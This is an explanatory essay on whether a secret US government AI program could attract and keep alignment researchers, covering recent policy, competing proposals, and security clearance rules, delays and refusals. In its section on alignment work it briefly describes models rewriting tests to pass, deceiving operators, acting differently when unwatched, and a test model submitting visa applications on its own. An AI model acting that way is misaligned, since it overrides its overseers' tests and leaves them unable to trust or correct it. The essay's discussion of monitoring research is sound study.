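# Could a Secret State AI Program Attract and Keep Alignment Researchers?

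## A secret state AI program and the people it would need

A secret state AI program is a government-directed effort to develop advanced AI in which the main research is classified, meaning that the law restricts it to approved people because its release would damage national security. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Such a program would need large numbers of engineers and chips and a great deal of electricity. It would also need alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. These researchers mostly work at companies and nonprofits. Many are not citizens of the country that would run the program, and some have quit jobs over military contracts. A government could therefore have the money and machines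 for a secret program but lack the people who know how to keep the resulting AI under control.

### The forms it could take

In the simplest form, a government agency, perhaps an intelligence agency, runs its own laboratory. It buys the computers, hires researchers as public employees and trains the models itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), known as Memorandum 11, President Trump told US national security agencies that they should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but could develop their own where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable.

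At a contractor-run laboratory, the state owns the site and a university or company employs the staff. The United States runs its nuclear weapons laboratories this way, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The Energy Department, which owns them, also leads the Genesis Mission, a program Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. Seven of the 26 challenges the department has published for it concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, and the department plans to have AI search its archive of weapons data, including the results of classified experiments. Genesis is still some way from a secret AI program, because its stated purpose is to use AI for research rather than to build the most advanced AI in secret. But the department already has the sites, the supercomputers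 and experience keeping work secret.

The state could also bring a private AI company under secrecy. The company would keep its staff and models, while the government would classify the research and decide who may see it. To classify research that the company pays for itself, the government would generally need a contract, a purchase or a new law, because President Obama's 2009 classification order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it.

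A secret program run through the AI companies is attractive because they already have the expertise. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on Memorandum 11 by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the government as a customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The government therefore puts pressure on the companies through contracts, which it can threaten to terminate. On the day he signed the memorandum, Trump also spoke to reporters about a "partnership" with the AI companies, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported as openness to partial government ownership. Partial ownership would not make any research secret, but it would make it easier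 to do so later.

The staffing problem depends on how the program is set up. An agency or a weapons laboratory would have to persuade most of its alignment researchers to move. A company under state secrecy would already have a team but would have to bring it under the new rules, and it would lose researchers who were shut out of their own projects or resigned.

### What is publicly known in December 2026

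The most formal proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which makes non-binding recommendations to Congress. It published 32 of them on November 19, 2024. The top one, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The commission described AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) recommends giving the project national priority. Two commissioners discussed the idea with Axios (2025) the following February.

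The name "Manhattan Project" suggests secrecy, but how much the commissioners had in mind is less clear. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, interpreted the comparison literally, as a call for a classified program led by the military, and proposed the Apollo moon program as a better model. By their figures, each program cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, which would be some $100 billion today, yet Apollo was public and civilian. So a government can spend on this scale without hiding the work, and secrecy is a separate decision with its own drawbacks. The nuclear comparison persisted at least until September 2026, when Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it steers AI policy off course.

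Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is the nearest thing to an official foundation for such a program. He gave officials 90 days to plan for computing that includes new AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements", if funding allows. He gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These could include help with vetting the companies' staff, joint security research and better protection for data centers. A classified annex was due within 90 days, by early September. He also ordered work to begin on a reserve of outside AI specialists the government could call on.

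A secret program would need nearly all of this, but so would a much more ordinary policy. Agencies that want to run commercial models on secret networks also need secure computers, and companies whose models foreign spies want to steal have their own reasons to vet staff. The ordinary reading fits the text better, since most of the memorandum is about buying AI quickly from several suppliers. Outsiders cannot judge the annex, and it is not the only AI document the White House has withheld. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 officials said a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models was finished, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it.

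According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence in October to lead an AI task force he calls the "Super Intelligence Force", with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That subject comes close to alignment. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not take up new laws or rules, and the Pentagon's member is to build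 a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and other incidents.

These plans are for monitoring companies and include no announced plan to build AI. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, so its conclusions were still pending in early December 2026. By then, according to the public record, the government had not announced a secret program to develop advanced AI. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that no program exists than it would be for most policies, because a government could start one without telling anybody.

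### What alignment researchers do, and why they would have to be inside

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well against examples, tests and ratings, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can score well while doing something else. For example, a model scored on whether software passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

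Alignment researchers work on this gap in several ways. Some design better training signals, so that cheating is rewarded less. Others set up situations in which cheating would be rewarded and test whether the model cheats, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A third group tries to read the model's internal computations, since its explanations of its behavior may be false. A fourth builds monitors and restrictions that would hold even if the model worked against its operators. The government calls much of this work "steerability" and "controllability". In Memorandum 11, the White House defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on both, so the American government already accepts, at least on paper, that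 it needs this work.

A secret program could get some alignment help from outside advisers. Researchers can develop methods on public models and publish them, and cleared engineers can apply what they read. If the secret models were similar to public ones, a good deal would carry over, but less would as the models diverged. A program that moved ahead of the companies would have systems that no outsider had studied, with failures that no published test was designed to catch. Many problems also have to be fixed in training, which requires a researcher who can see the training data and the half-finished versions of the model, notice that something has gone wrong, and get the next run changed. An adviser who sees a finished system for two weeks can report a problem but will seldom know what caused it.

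Secrecy also makes outside advisers harder to find. Anyone who examines a classified model in detail needs most of the permissions an employee needs, so the pool of possible advisers shrinks for the same reasons as the pool of possible staff.

### Classification, compartments and need to know

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to how much damage its release could do. A person needs a security clearance to see any of it. A clearance is an official finding, made after a background investigation, that the person may receive classified information. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their task requires that particular information. For the most sensitive work, officials create compartments open only to named, cleared people who need them for their task. Two researchers with identical clearances may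 work in the same building for years without being allowed to discuss their work with each other. Classified material stays in approved rooms and on separate networks. People who have had access usually must submit what they plan to write or say in public to their employer or the state for pre-publication review, even after they leave.

These rules are meant to limit the harm that one spy or careless employee can do. They suit work that managers can divide into parts, but alignment research is hard to divide. Someone investigating whether a model deceives its operators may want its training data, the results of its hacking tests and records of how agencies use it, and officials would have good security reasons to put each of those in a separate compartment. Alignment researchers also learn from open criticism and build careers on published papers. In a classified program they would have to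 give up much of both, and they would know that before they joined.

### Four ways of losing people

A program can lose the alignment researchers it wants in four ways. Some are ineligible because of citizenship or something in their past. Others would qualify and accept, but the background investigation lasts so long that they take another job or arrive after the important decisions have been made. Some refuse because of conscience, pay, secrecy or distrust of the government. Others join and later leave, which counts toward attrition, the rate at which staff depart for any reason. A program attracts researchers by limiting the first three losses and keeps them by limiting the fourth.

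It helps to separate the four losses because their remedies differ. Higher pay won't help recruit someone the law excludes, and a faster investigation won't help with someone who objects to the work. The losses also compound. If a program kept 70 percent of people at each step, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would end with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, of the people it wanted. Multiplying the rates can mislead when they come from separate studies, since the same person may be counted in two of them. For example, a foreign national who would have refused anyway could be counted as two losses instead of one.

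When an existing company comes under state secrecy, its alignment researchers are already employees, so if the new rules exclude one of them, the departure looks like attrition even though the cause is ineligibility. It is safer to classify departures by cause, treating researchers as joining when they accept the new terms and as leaving only if they accept and later go.

The evidence on these losses is uneven. Proposals for and criticisms of a secret program show what informed people expect and why, but not how many researchers would act as predicted. Clearance rules and processing records are the firmest evidence on ineligibility and delay, though they describe applicants in general. Workforce counts can show how much of the field the citizenship rules would affect. The evidence on refusal includes surveys and job-choice studies, in which people choose between invented job offers so that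 analysts can estimate how much pay they would give up to avoid, say, secrecy. People may choose differently when they have a real offer. Scientists who entered secret laboratories in the 1940s and afterwards made real choices, but they faced a different threat and a different job market. The conduct of AI researchers since their employers took on classified contracts is the closest comparison, but the numbers are small, and resignations are reported more often than decisions to stay.

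## What proposals and critics predict

Most people who have written about a state AI project debated whether the government should run one and gave staffing only a few sentences. Their claims about staffing are predictions rather than measurements, but they are useful because the disagreement depends on a few questions that evidence can address, such as where else the researchers could work.

### Reasons to expect that researchers would accept

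The best-known optimist is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking. In the chapter *The Project*, he argues that AI much smarter than people would be a decisive weapon and that startups could not protect it from Chinese spies. He therefore predicts that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a merger of companies that is voluntary mainly in name. He expects a core team of "a few hundred researchers" to then move to a secure site. They would face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, work in a SCIF (a sealed, guarded facility for highly classified material) and have "reduced freedom to leave".

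Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on whether researchers would agree to join. He calls taking part a duty to the free world and writes that life at the site "won't be so bad", because San Francisco's AI researchers already live as if in a small college town and would simply move together. His evidence about their views is that he raised the idea with friends there, and most came to agree that a government project seemed obvious. But his friends were agreeing with a forecast about the government, and someone can accept that forecast without being willing to join the project.

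The forecast that a state will build a secret AI program is open to doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, yet governments have mostly bought them from private companies. If AI followed that pattern, few researchers would have to decide whether to join a secret program.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed a less military project in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He would compel the leading AI companies to join a public-private venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. Only the riskiest training would have to happen in secure government data centers, and some of the sites would be top secret. Independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research would shape the project's research priorities, "if they aren't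 outright recruited to run it".

Few of these researchers can examine the largest models without restrictions, and fewer can afford extensive tests, so Hammond also wants the government to pay for both. For people whose work depends on access, that is probably a better reason to move than duty. But his plan compels only companies, and a company under government orders cannot make its staff stay. Hammond does not consider refusal. He also wants the project to build models that may be dangerous, in order to study how they fail, which would strongly attract some alignment researchers but be unacceptable to others. Most of his sites would not be top secret, so someone who declined a clearance might still work at one of those.

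*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the AI and national security advisory company Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. It recommends putting the research in new facilities far from cities, where eavesdropping would be harder, and monitoring staff closely, which might include reviewing their personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris concede that this would frustrate researchers and that some may not want to relocate. But they write that many consider the work "a calling rather than a job", and that the best would put up with the conditions "rather than be left behind".

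The authors present that last prediction as their own suspicion, not as a finding from their 100 interviews. Some of what they heard is evidence against it. They describe most AI companies as having a deep cultural aversion to anything beyond token security measures, and most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. People who consider their work a calling might also be especially unwilling to do it badly.

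### Reasons to expect refusal

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects the opposite. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he considers how AI companies would have to protect their models from the most capable foreign spies. Staff might need to be citizens, or even born in the country, with no close friends or relatives in hostile states. Investigators could ask about their finances, sex lives and drug use. Staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and they would work without personal devices or everyday software such as Slack, in windowless rooms that he compares to shipping containers. He concludes that these rules are "likely to severely impact recruitment and retention" and would slow research.

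Belfield has no data on how many people would leave. His list of restrictions is much more specific than Aschenbrenner's picture of a college town in the desert, but whether researchers would leave depends on where else they could work. Belfield is discussing companies, and if only one adopted such rules, its staff could move to a competitor. He accepts this, and expects companies to hold back unless the government makes their competitors do the same. Under a national program, researchers could have fewer alternatives. Belfield's own proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, might eventually absorb the remaining advanced projects and become the only buyer of the best AI chips. Anyone who refused the restrictions would then have to give up work on the most advanced models. Alignment researchers could still move to universities and nonprofits, which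 makes them easier to lose than engineers who need enormous computers.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) adds the problem of vetting. Standard background checks can take months or years and might be impossible to complete for many of the people a project would want, because a large share of top AI researchers come from China. The article also quotes Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The wartime Los Alamos laboratory did not have to compete with wealthy technology companies for staff.

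Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research organization RAND on protecting AI models from theft, replied in the same article that critics exaggerate how many people the strictest rules would cover. He said that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model, and that only small groups would have to work in isolation.

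His reply is less reassuring about alignment researchers than about the workforce as a whole. Those who study a model's internal computations work with the weights or with data derived from them. Others know which training methods failed and why, and this knowledge may be secret too. Researchers at leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If the program has to protect ideas as well as files, it will have to isolate a large group instead of a small one.

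*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan-style project mainly because rival states would see it as a threat to their survival and try to sabotage it. This argument does not rely on staffing, but the threat of sabotage could still affect recruitment. Harris and Harris expect the project's data center to attract sabotage and even military attack, and want it far from towns so that fewer bystanders would be hurt. Researchers would presumably consider that danger when deciding whether to move nearby.

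### Joining in order to influence the program

A researcher who dislikes everything about a secret program may still have a reason to join. The program would decide, for example, whether to keep training a model after an ambiguous safety test, and the people inside it would have the most influence on that decision. This justifies joining only if the program is likely to go ahead without the researcher, the researcher can change some of its decisions, and the improvements outweigh whatever the researcher adds to the program's speed or respectability.

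A program could plausibly go ahead without any one researcher, but it is much less plausible that it would go ahead unchanged if all of them refused. Each researcher could therefore be right that refusing alone would achieve nothing, while together they could make possible a program that most of them think should not exist.

Whether alignment researchers could change a program's decisions would depend on their powers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes some powers in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many people she interviewed or who they were. She does not discuss recruitment either, but joining for influence would make sense in the kind of program she describes. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though prolonging the halt would need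 approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to convince a board with legal authority that it was safe. Staff could also take disagreements to reviewers outside their own chain of command.

The prospects look poor without such powers. Many insiders at AI companies told Harris and Harris that they did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release it. A state program would face less commercial pressure, but Harris and Harris want it to stay well ahead of China, which would also create pressure.

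The security rules could also weaken researchers' influence. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organization, and "voice", staying and objecting. Belfield applies the distinction to allied governments and companies, which could raise concerns during his proposed partnership and withdraw at any time. It applies equally to employees, since managers have more reason to listen to people who are hard to replace and free to resign. Under the "reduced freedom to leave" that Aschenbrenner expects, researchers who joined to gain influence would lose much of it as soon as they started.

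### The selection argument

It matters which alignment researchers a program has, as well as how many. If the people most worried about misuse or haste are the first to refuse or resign, those who remain will differ from the original group in judgment, and the program will make different decisions even if it fills every post.

Suppose a hypothetical program tries to recruit 100 alignment researchers. Faced with an ambiguous safety test, 40 of them would delay the next training run and 60 would proceed. Three-quarters of the cautious group refuse to join, but only a quarter of the others do. The program gets 10 cautious researchers and 45 others, so the cautious share falls from 40 percent to about 18 percent. If refusals had been unrelated to caution, a team of the same size would include about 22 cautious people. If the program picks three staff members at random to review the test, the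 chance that at least one favors delay is about 46 percent, compared with about 79 percent on the other team. Both teams would have 55 qualified people, so they would look identical from outside.

The same process could continue after hiring. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that, without strong safeguards, an organization's incentives "will naturally favor those with less conservative safety assessments". She cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, but it supports her point only indirectly because it describes competition between AI teams, not between colleagues. Still, it is plausible that managers in a race would promote people who help them go faster, and that people whose warnings are ignored would leave.

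The weaker premise is that the most worried people would be the first to refuse. Someone who fears what a government would do with powerful AI has an obvious reason to stay away, but someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI may want to join for that reason. Harris and Harris, who spoke with only 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies, found that alignment researchers rarely put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI below 10 percent. Typical estimates ran from 10 to 80 percent. Serious worry about losing control evidently did not keep these researchers from taking those jobs, although they could resign more easily than staff under state secrecy.

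Selection at the hiring stage would probably filter out researchers who object to how the state uses AI more than those who worry about controlling it. Cautious researchers might join and then leave. Excluding foreign nationals would also shrink the team, but there is no obvious reason it would make the remaining researchers less cautious.

Automating AI research would not necessarily reduce the need for human staff. Aschenbrenner expects the project to build AI systems that take over AI research, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Each missing skeptic would also matter more in a small team.

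### Criticism from outside

People who refuse to join can still publish, campaign and press legislators for oversight. Some of the most useful criticism requires no access to secret information. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy raises the risk of losing control of AI and of concentrating power in too few hands. It would also be hard for a government to hide that a large program existed, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it.

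But outsiders would not see the test results. They could argue that secret programs are dangerous in general, but not that a particular model had deceived its testers last month. Officials could answer any specific accusation by saying that the critic did not know the facts, and few people would be able to judge who was right. Readers of the Gladstone report have a similar problem. Harris and Harris say that the government has tools for dealing with researchers who fail the security checks, but the explanation is blacked out.

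Companies control what outsiders learn even without classification. Dozens of people in government and at AI companies complained to Harris and Harris that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Classification would add criminal penalties for anyone who bypassed those teams. Belfield warns of what can happen when few people can check a claim, citing the Cold War, when secrecy helped produce false American alarms about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

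Some roles fall between joining the program and staying out of it. Hastings-Woodhouse would fill the program's board partly from independent safety organizations. Board members would have the same access as staff, including to the important evidence, but they would have to follow the same secrecy rules. She would also place researchers who develop ways to verify AI treaties outside the core project, with less demanding clearances.

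Refusal may have the most effect before a program has hired its staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. In a group that small, a few dozen people who refused together and stated their conditions for joining could be hard to replace. They could bargain over pause powers or the freedom to resign without seeing anything classified. Their leverage would depend on officials believing that the program needed them, and it would shrink once enough of their colleagues signed up.

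## Security clearance: who qualifies, how long it takes, who is refused

Belfield and others predicted that a secret program would lose many of its researchers because of vetting. American clearance rules and records help show how much of that loss would come from ineligibility and delay.

### From job offer to continuous vetting

People cannot apply for an American security clearance on their own. An agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to offer them work that requires one and sponsor them. Alignment researchers at a nonprofit without such a contract therefore cannot get cleared in advance in case they are later asked to advise a secret program.

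The candidate completes a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview the candidate and people who know them. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. DCSA makes 85 percent of those decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

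Intelligence agencies may also require a psychological or medical examination and a polygraph test. The polygraph records bodily responses such as breathing and sweating while an examiner asks about espionage, leaks, crime, drugs and false answers on the forms. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2017, govern clearance decisions across the executive branch and bar officials from rejecting someone solely because of the examiner's technical reading of the test. But refusing a required polygraph normally ends the application, even for a researcher who considers polygraphs unscientific.

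Vetting continues after approval. Investigators used to re-examine cleared people every few years. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favor of continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance. Even an alert that turns out to be trivial can interrupt a career. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, contractors complained to officials in 2026 that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program, and that the government has no reliable timeline for resolving one.

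### Levels, compartments and citizenship

Secret and Top Secret clearances require different depths of investigation. The Department of Energy, which would probably be in charge if the program were at a weapons laboratory, has its own equivalents, L and Q. GAO's audit places L in the same investigative tier as Secret, and Q in the same tier as Top Secret and access to intelligence compartments. The department applies the same guidelines as other agencies. Alignment researchers would probably need Top Secret or Q clearances, and the agency that controls each compartment would have to approve them separately.

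Only US citizens, including naturalized citizens, can receive a clearance. Permanent residents don't qualify. President Clinton's 1995 order on access to classified information includes a narrow exception, which contractors call a limited access authorization. A foreign national with special expertise may see particular classified information for a specific project if there is a compelling need, if the government could release that information to the person's home country, and if investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractors' staff, the authorization covers information only up to the Secret level and excludes intelligence information and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets.

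The exception might let a Canadian researcher test one Secret system under a particular contract, but it would help little with a Top Secret model whose existence the government wanted to hide from every other country. It would help a Chinese citizen even less, because American officials would be very unlikely to release the program's secrets to China.

### Where alignment researchers could run into trouble

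ODNI's directive contains 13 guidelines, covering subjects from debt to mental health. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person, so a problem under one guideline doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant, but they must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". The guidelines don't list opposition to military AI or lawful criticism of the government as problems. The guideline on allegiance covers sympathy with people who use illegal means to influence the government, which might matter to someone close to a protest group that blocks entrances.

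The foreign influence guideline is probably the most important for this workforce. Ties to a relative, friend or professional associate abroad count against a candidate if they create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Sharing a home with someone can also count against a candidate, whatever that person's citizenship. Adjudicators consider which country is involved and whether it targets Americans to obtain secrets. A candidate with a sister in Toronto should have an easier time than one with a sister in Shanghai. Deep, longstanding ties to the United States can outweigh these concerns. In a 2017 Department of Defense case, officials objected to an applicant's ties to Afghanistan, but the applicant asked for a hearing and won. The applicant was seeking access to sensitive information, which requires less than a clearance, but officials used the same kind of guidelines.

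Under the foreign preference guideline, dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify a candidate, but concealing a foreign passport, applying for a new foreign citizenship, or taking a job with a foreign government can. Read literally, the guideline would cover an American who spent a year working at the UK AI Security Institute. An adjudicator could excuse such work because Britain poses little security risk, but the candidate would still have to explain it.

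Drug use is a more common problem, but candidates can usually fix it. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and ODNI's directive allows no waiver. The Justice Department moved medical marijuana to a less restrictive legal category in April 2026, but Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026) explains that continued use is still disqualifying, even where state law permits it. Past use is less serious if it was long ago or infrequent, or if the candidate has stopped and signs a promise to abstain. According to ClearanceJobs, drug-related denials in 2025 usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use or said they intended to continue. The Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals has refused people over drugs alone, for example in *PSH-26-0079* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI expects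 the drug rules to disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley. The rules probably discourage more people than they disqualify, since a researcher who is willing to stop and tell the truth has a reasonable chance of being cleared.

The outside activities guideline is awkward for people who belong to a research community. It covers paid or volunteer work for any foreign organization and for American organizations that analyze or publish on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology, which would include many AI policy nonprofits. The researcher can get a security office to approve the activity or give it up.

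The guideline on protected information applies to company secrets as well as government ones. A researcher who gave a journalist internal documents about a dangerous model would have to explain the disclosure, even if it served the public. A program that applied the guideline strictly could exclude some of the people most willing to raise an alarm.

Wealth need not be a problem. Unexplained affluence is a warning sign under the guidelines, but a researcher who became rich from company shares can document where the money came from. A large stake in a foreign company would raise separate questions.

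### How long it takes

Official clearance figures vary widely because they cover different parts of the process and different groups of people. The main government-wide source is the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials responsible for reforming the process. ClearanceJobs published DCSA's separate figures for defense contractors' staff in September 2026.

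| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent of cases, April–June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 49 days | 67 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent of cases, January–March 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 85 days | 148 days |
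| Whole process, defense contractors' staff, all cases, September 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | 197 days | 243 days |

The last row is probably the best guide for a secret program run through an AI company or a contractor. The government-wide averages include many military recruits, whose averages are very different from those of contractors' staff, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026). Most of the government-wide figures also omit the slowest tenth of cases. Alignment researchers may be overrepresented in that tenth, because investigators have more to check when someone has lived abroad or has many foreign contacts.

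For contractors, a Top Secret clearance took 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is using AI to speed up background checks. Faster checks alone would not shorten the adjudicator's decision, which is the longest stage.

An intelligence agency would take even longer. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, its agencies take 9 to 12 months on average, and already having a clearance may not speed up the process. The Institute for Law & AI gives a range of six months to over a year for a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence compartments. The government's targets for the whole process are 40 days for the Secret tier and 75 days for the Top Secret tier.

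Some people can start work before their investigation is finished. Officials can grant an interim clearance, which allows limited access, after checking the applicant's forms, fingerprints and the main databases. The Performance Accountability Council tracks preliminary determinations, a broader category that includes interim clearances. These took an average of 24 days in the top tier between April and June 2026. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting do not have to wait for a final decision to begin work.

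That estimate is much less encouraging for a secret AI program than it first appears. Only about half of agencies had supplied data the previous quarter, and the category includes jobs with no access to classified information. The latest increase came partly from a tripling of the lowest-level checks at the Department of Agriculture. Interim approval also does not usually give access to compartmented information. A researcher might therefore start work in a month but spend the rest of the year on unclassified tasks, unable to see the model.

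The backlog was growing in mid-2026. The council's main report shows 121,000 pending investigations at DCSA for April to June, up from 101,000 the previous quarter, while its supplement gives more than 152,000. Follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts, which rose to 27,000 cases, may explain much of the difference between the totals, but the council does not reconcile them. Clearance waits also affect agencies that hire technical staff. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was trying to rebuild after staff cuts, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

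None of these numbers is precise. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Agencies said they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. But Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council later changed one quarter's Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change. A planner could reasonably assume eight months to a year for a researcher who needs access to compartmented information, with some cases taking much longer.

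### Who is refused

Formal refusals are rare in the largest set of records. In fiscal year 2021 the Defense Department's central adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 percent, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. The cases included checks for ordinary employment and building passes, so this percentage understates the refusal rate for clearances.

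Denial rates vary widely among intelligence agencies. In fiscal year 2015, the last for which ODNI named individual agencies, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of its initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1 percent, and the FBI 0.1 percent. According to Jones, ODNI explained that the FBI may stop processing people with automatic disqualifiers before formally denying them. An agency with a very low denial rate can therefore still turn away many candidates.

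Newer figures are harder to find. ODNI included a table of denials and revocations in its report for fiscal year 2017, but withheld the percentages when it first released the 2019 edition (Aftergood 2021, *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*). On the available evidence, probably fewer than one in ten citizens who complete the process would be formally refused. Alignment researchers might be refused more often than average because of foreign ties and drug use, or less often because few have debts or criminal records. No published figures separate them from other applicants.

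A refused candidate can usually appeal within the government. Clinton's order normally requires agencies to give written reasons, let the person respond and allow an appeal to a panel. Contractors' staff can have a fuller hearing at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, with an administrative judge, witnesses and cross-examination. A candidate whom the agency drops before a formal denial may have nothing to appeal. Courts offer little help, since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outsiders should not ordinarily second-guess the substance of a clearance decision.

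### Duties that continue after the job

Before seeing classified information, a researcher signs a lifelong agreement to protect it. The courts also enforce pre-publication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without this review, though the government did not argue in that case that the book contained secrets.

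An alignment researcher could find it hard to separate secret knowledge from general expertise. Suppose someone learned in a secret program that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. After moving to a university, the researcher might want to publish an experiment showing the same thing in a public model. Government reviewers could object that the choice of experiment revealed a secret result. Even if they eventually approved the paper, another team might publish first.

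Under a separate ODNI directive that took effect in 2017, clearance holders must also get approval for personal foreign travel and report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. These could include a partner or a good friend from graduate school. Unlike the duty of secrecy, these requirements end when access ends, but researchers with families abroad would have to meet them throughout the job.

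### Revocation as punishment

A clearance can also end for reasons outside the normal process. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the revocation of clearances held by about 50 former intelligence officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he withdrew access to classified information from political opponents, including former President Biden, and from Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented government whistleblowers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced revocations for 37 current and former officials.

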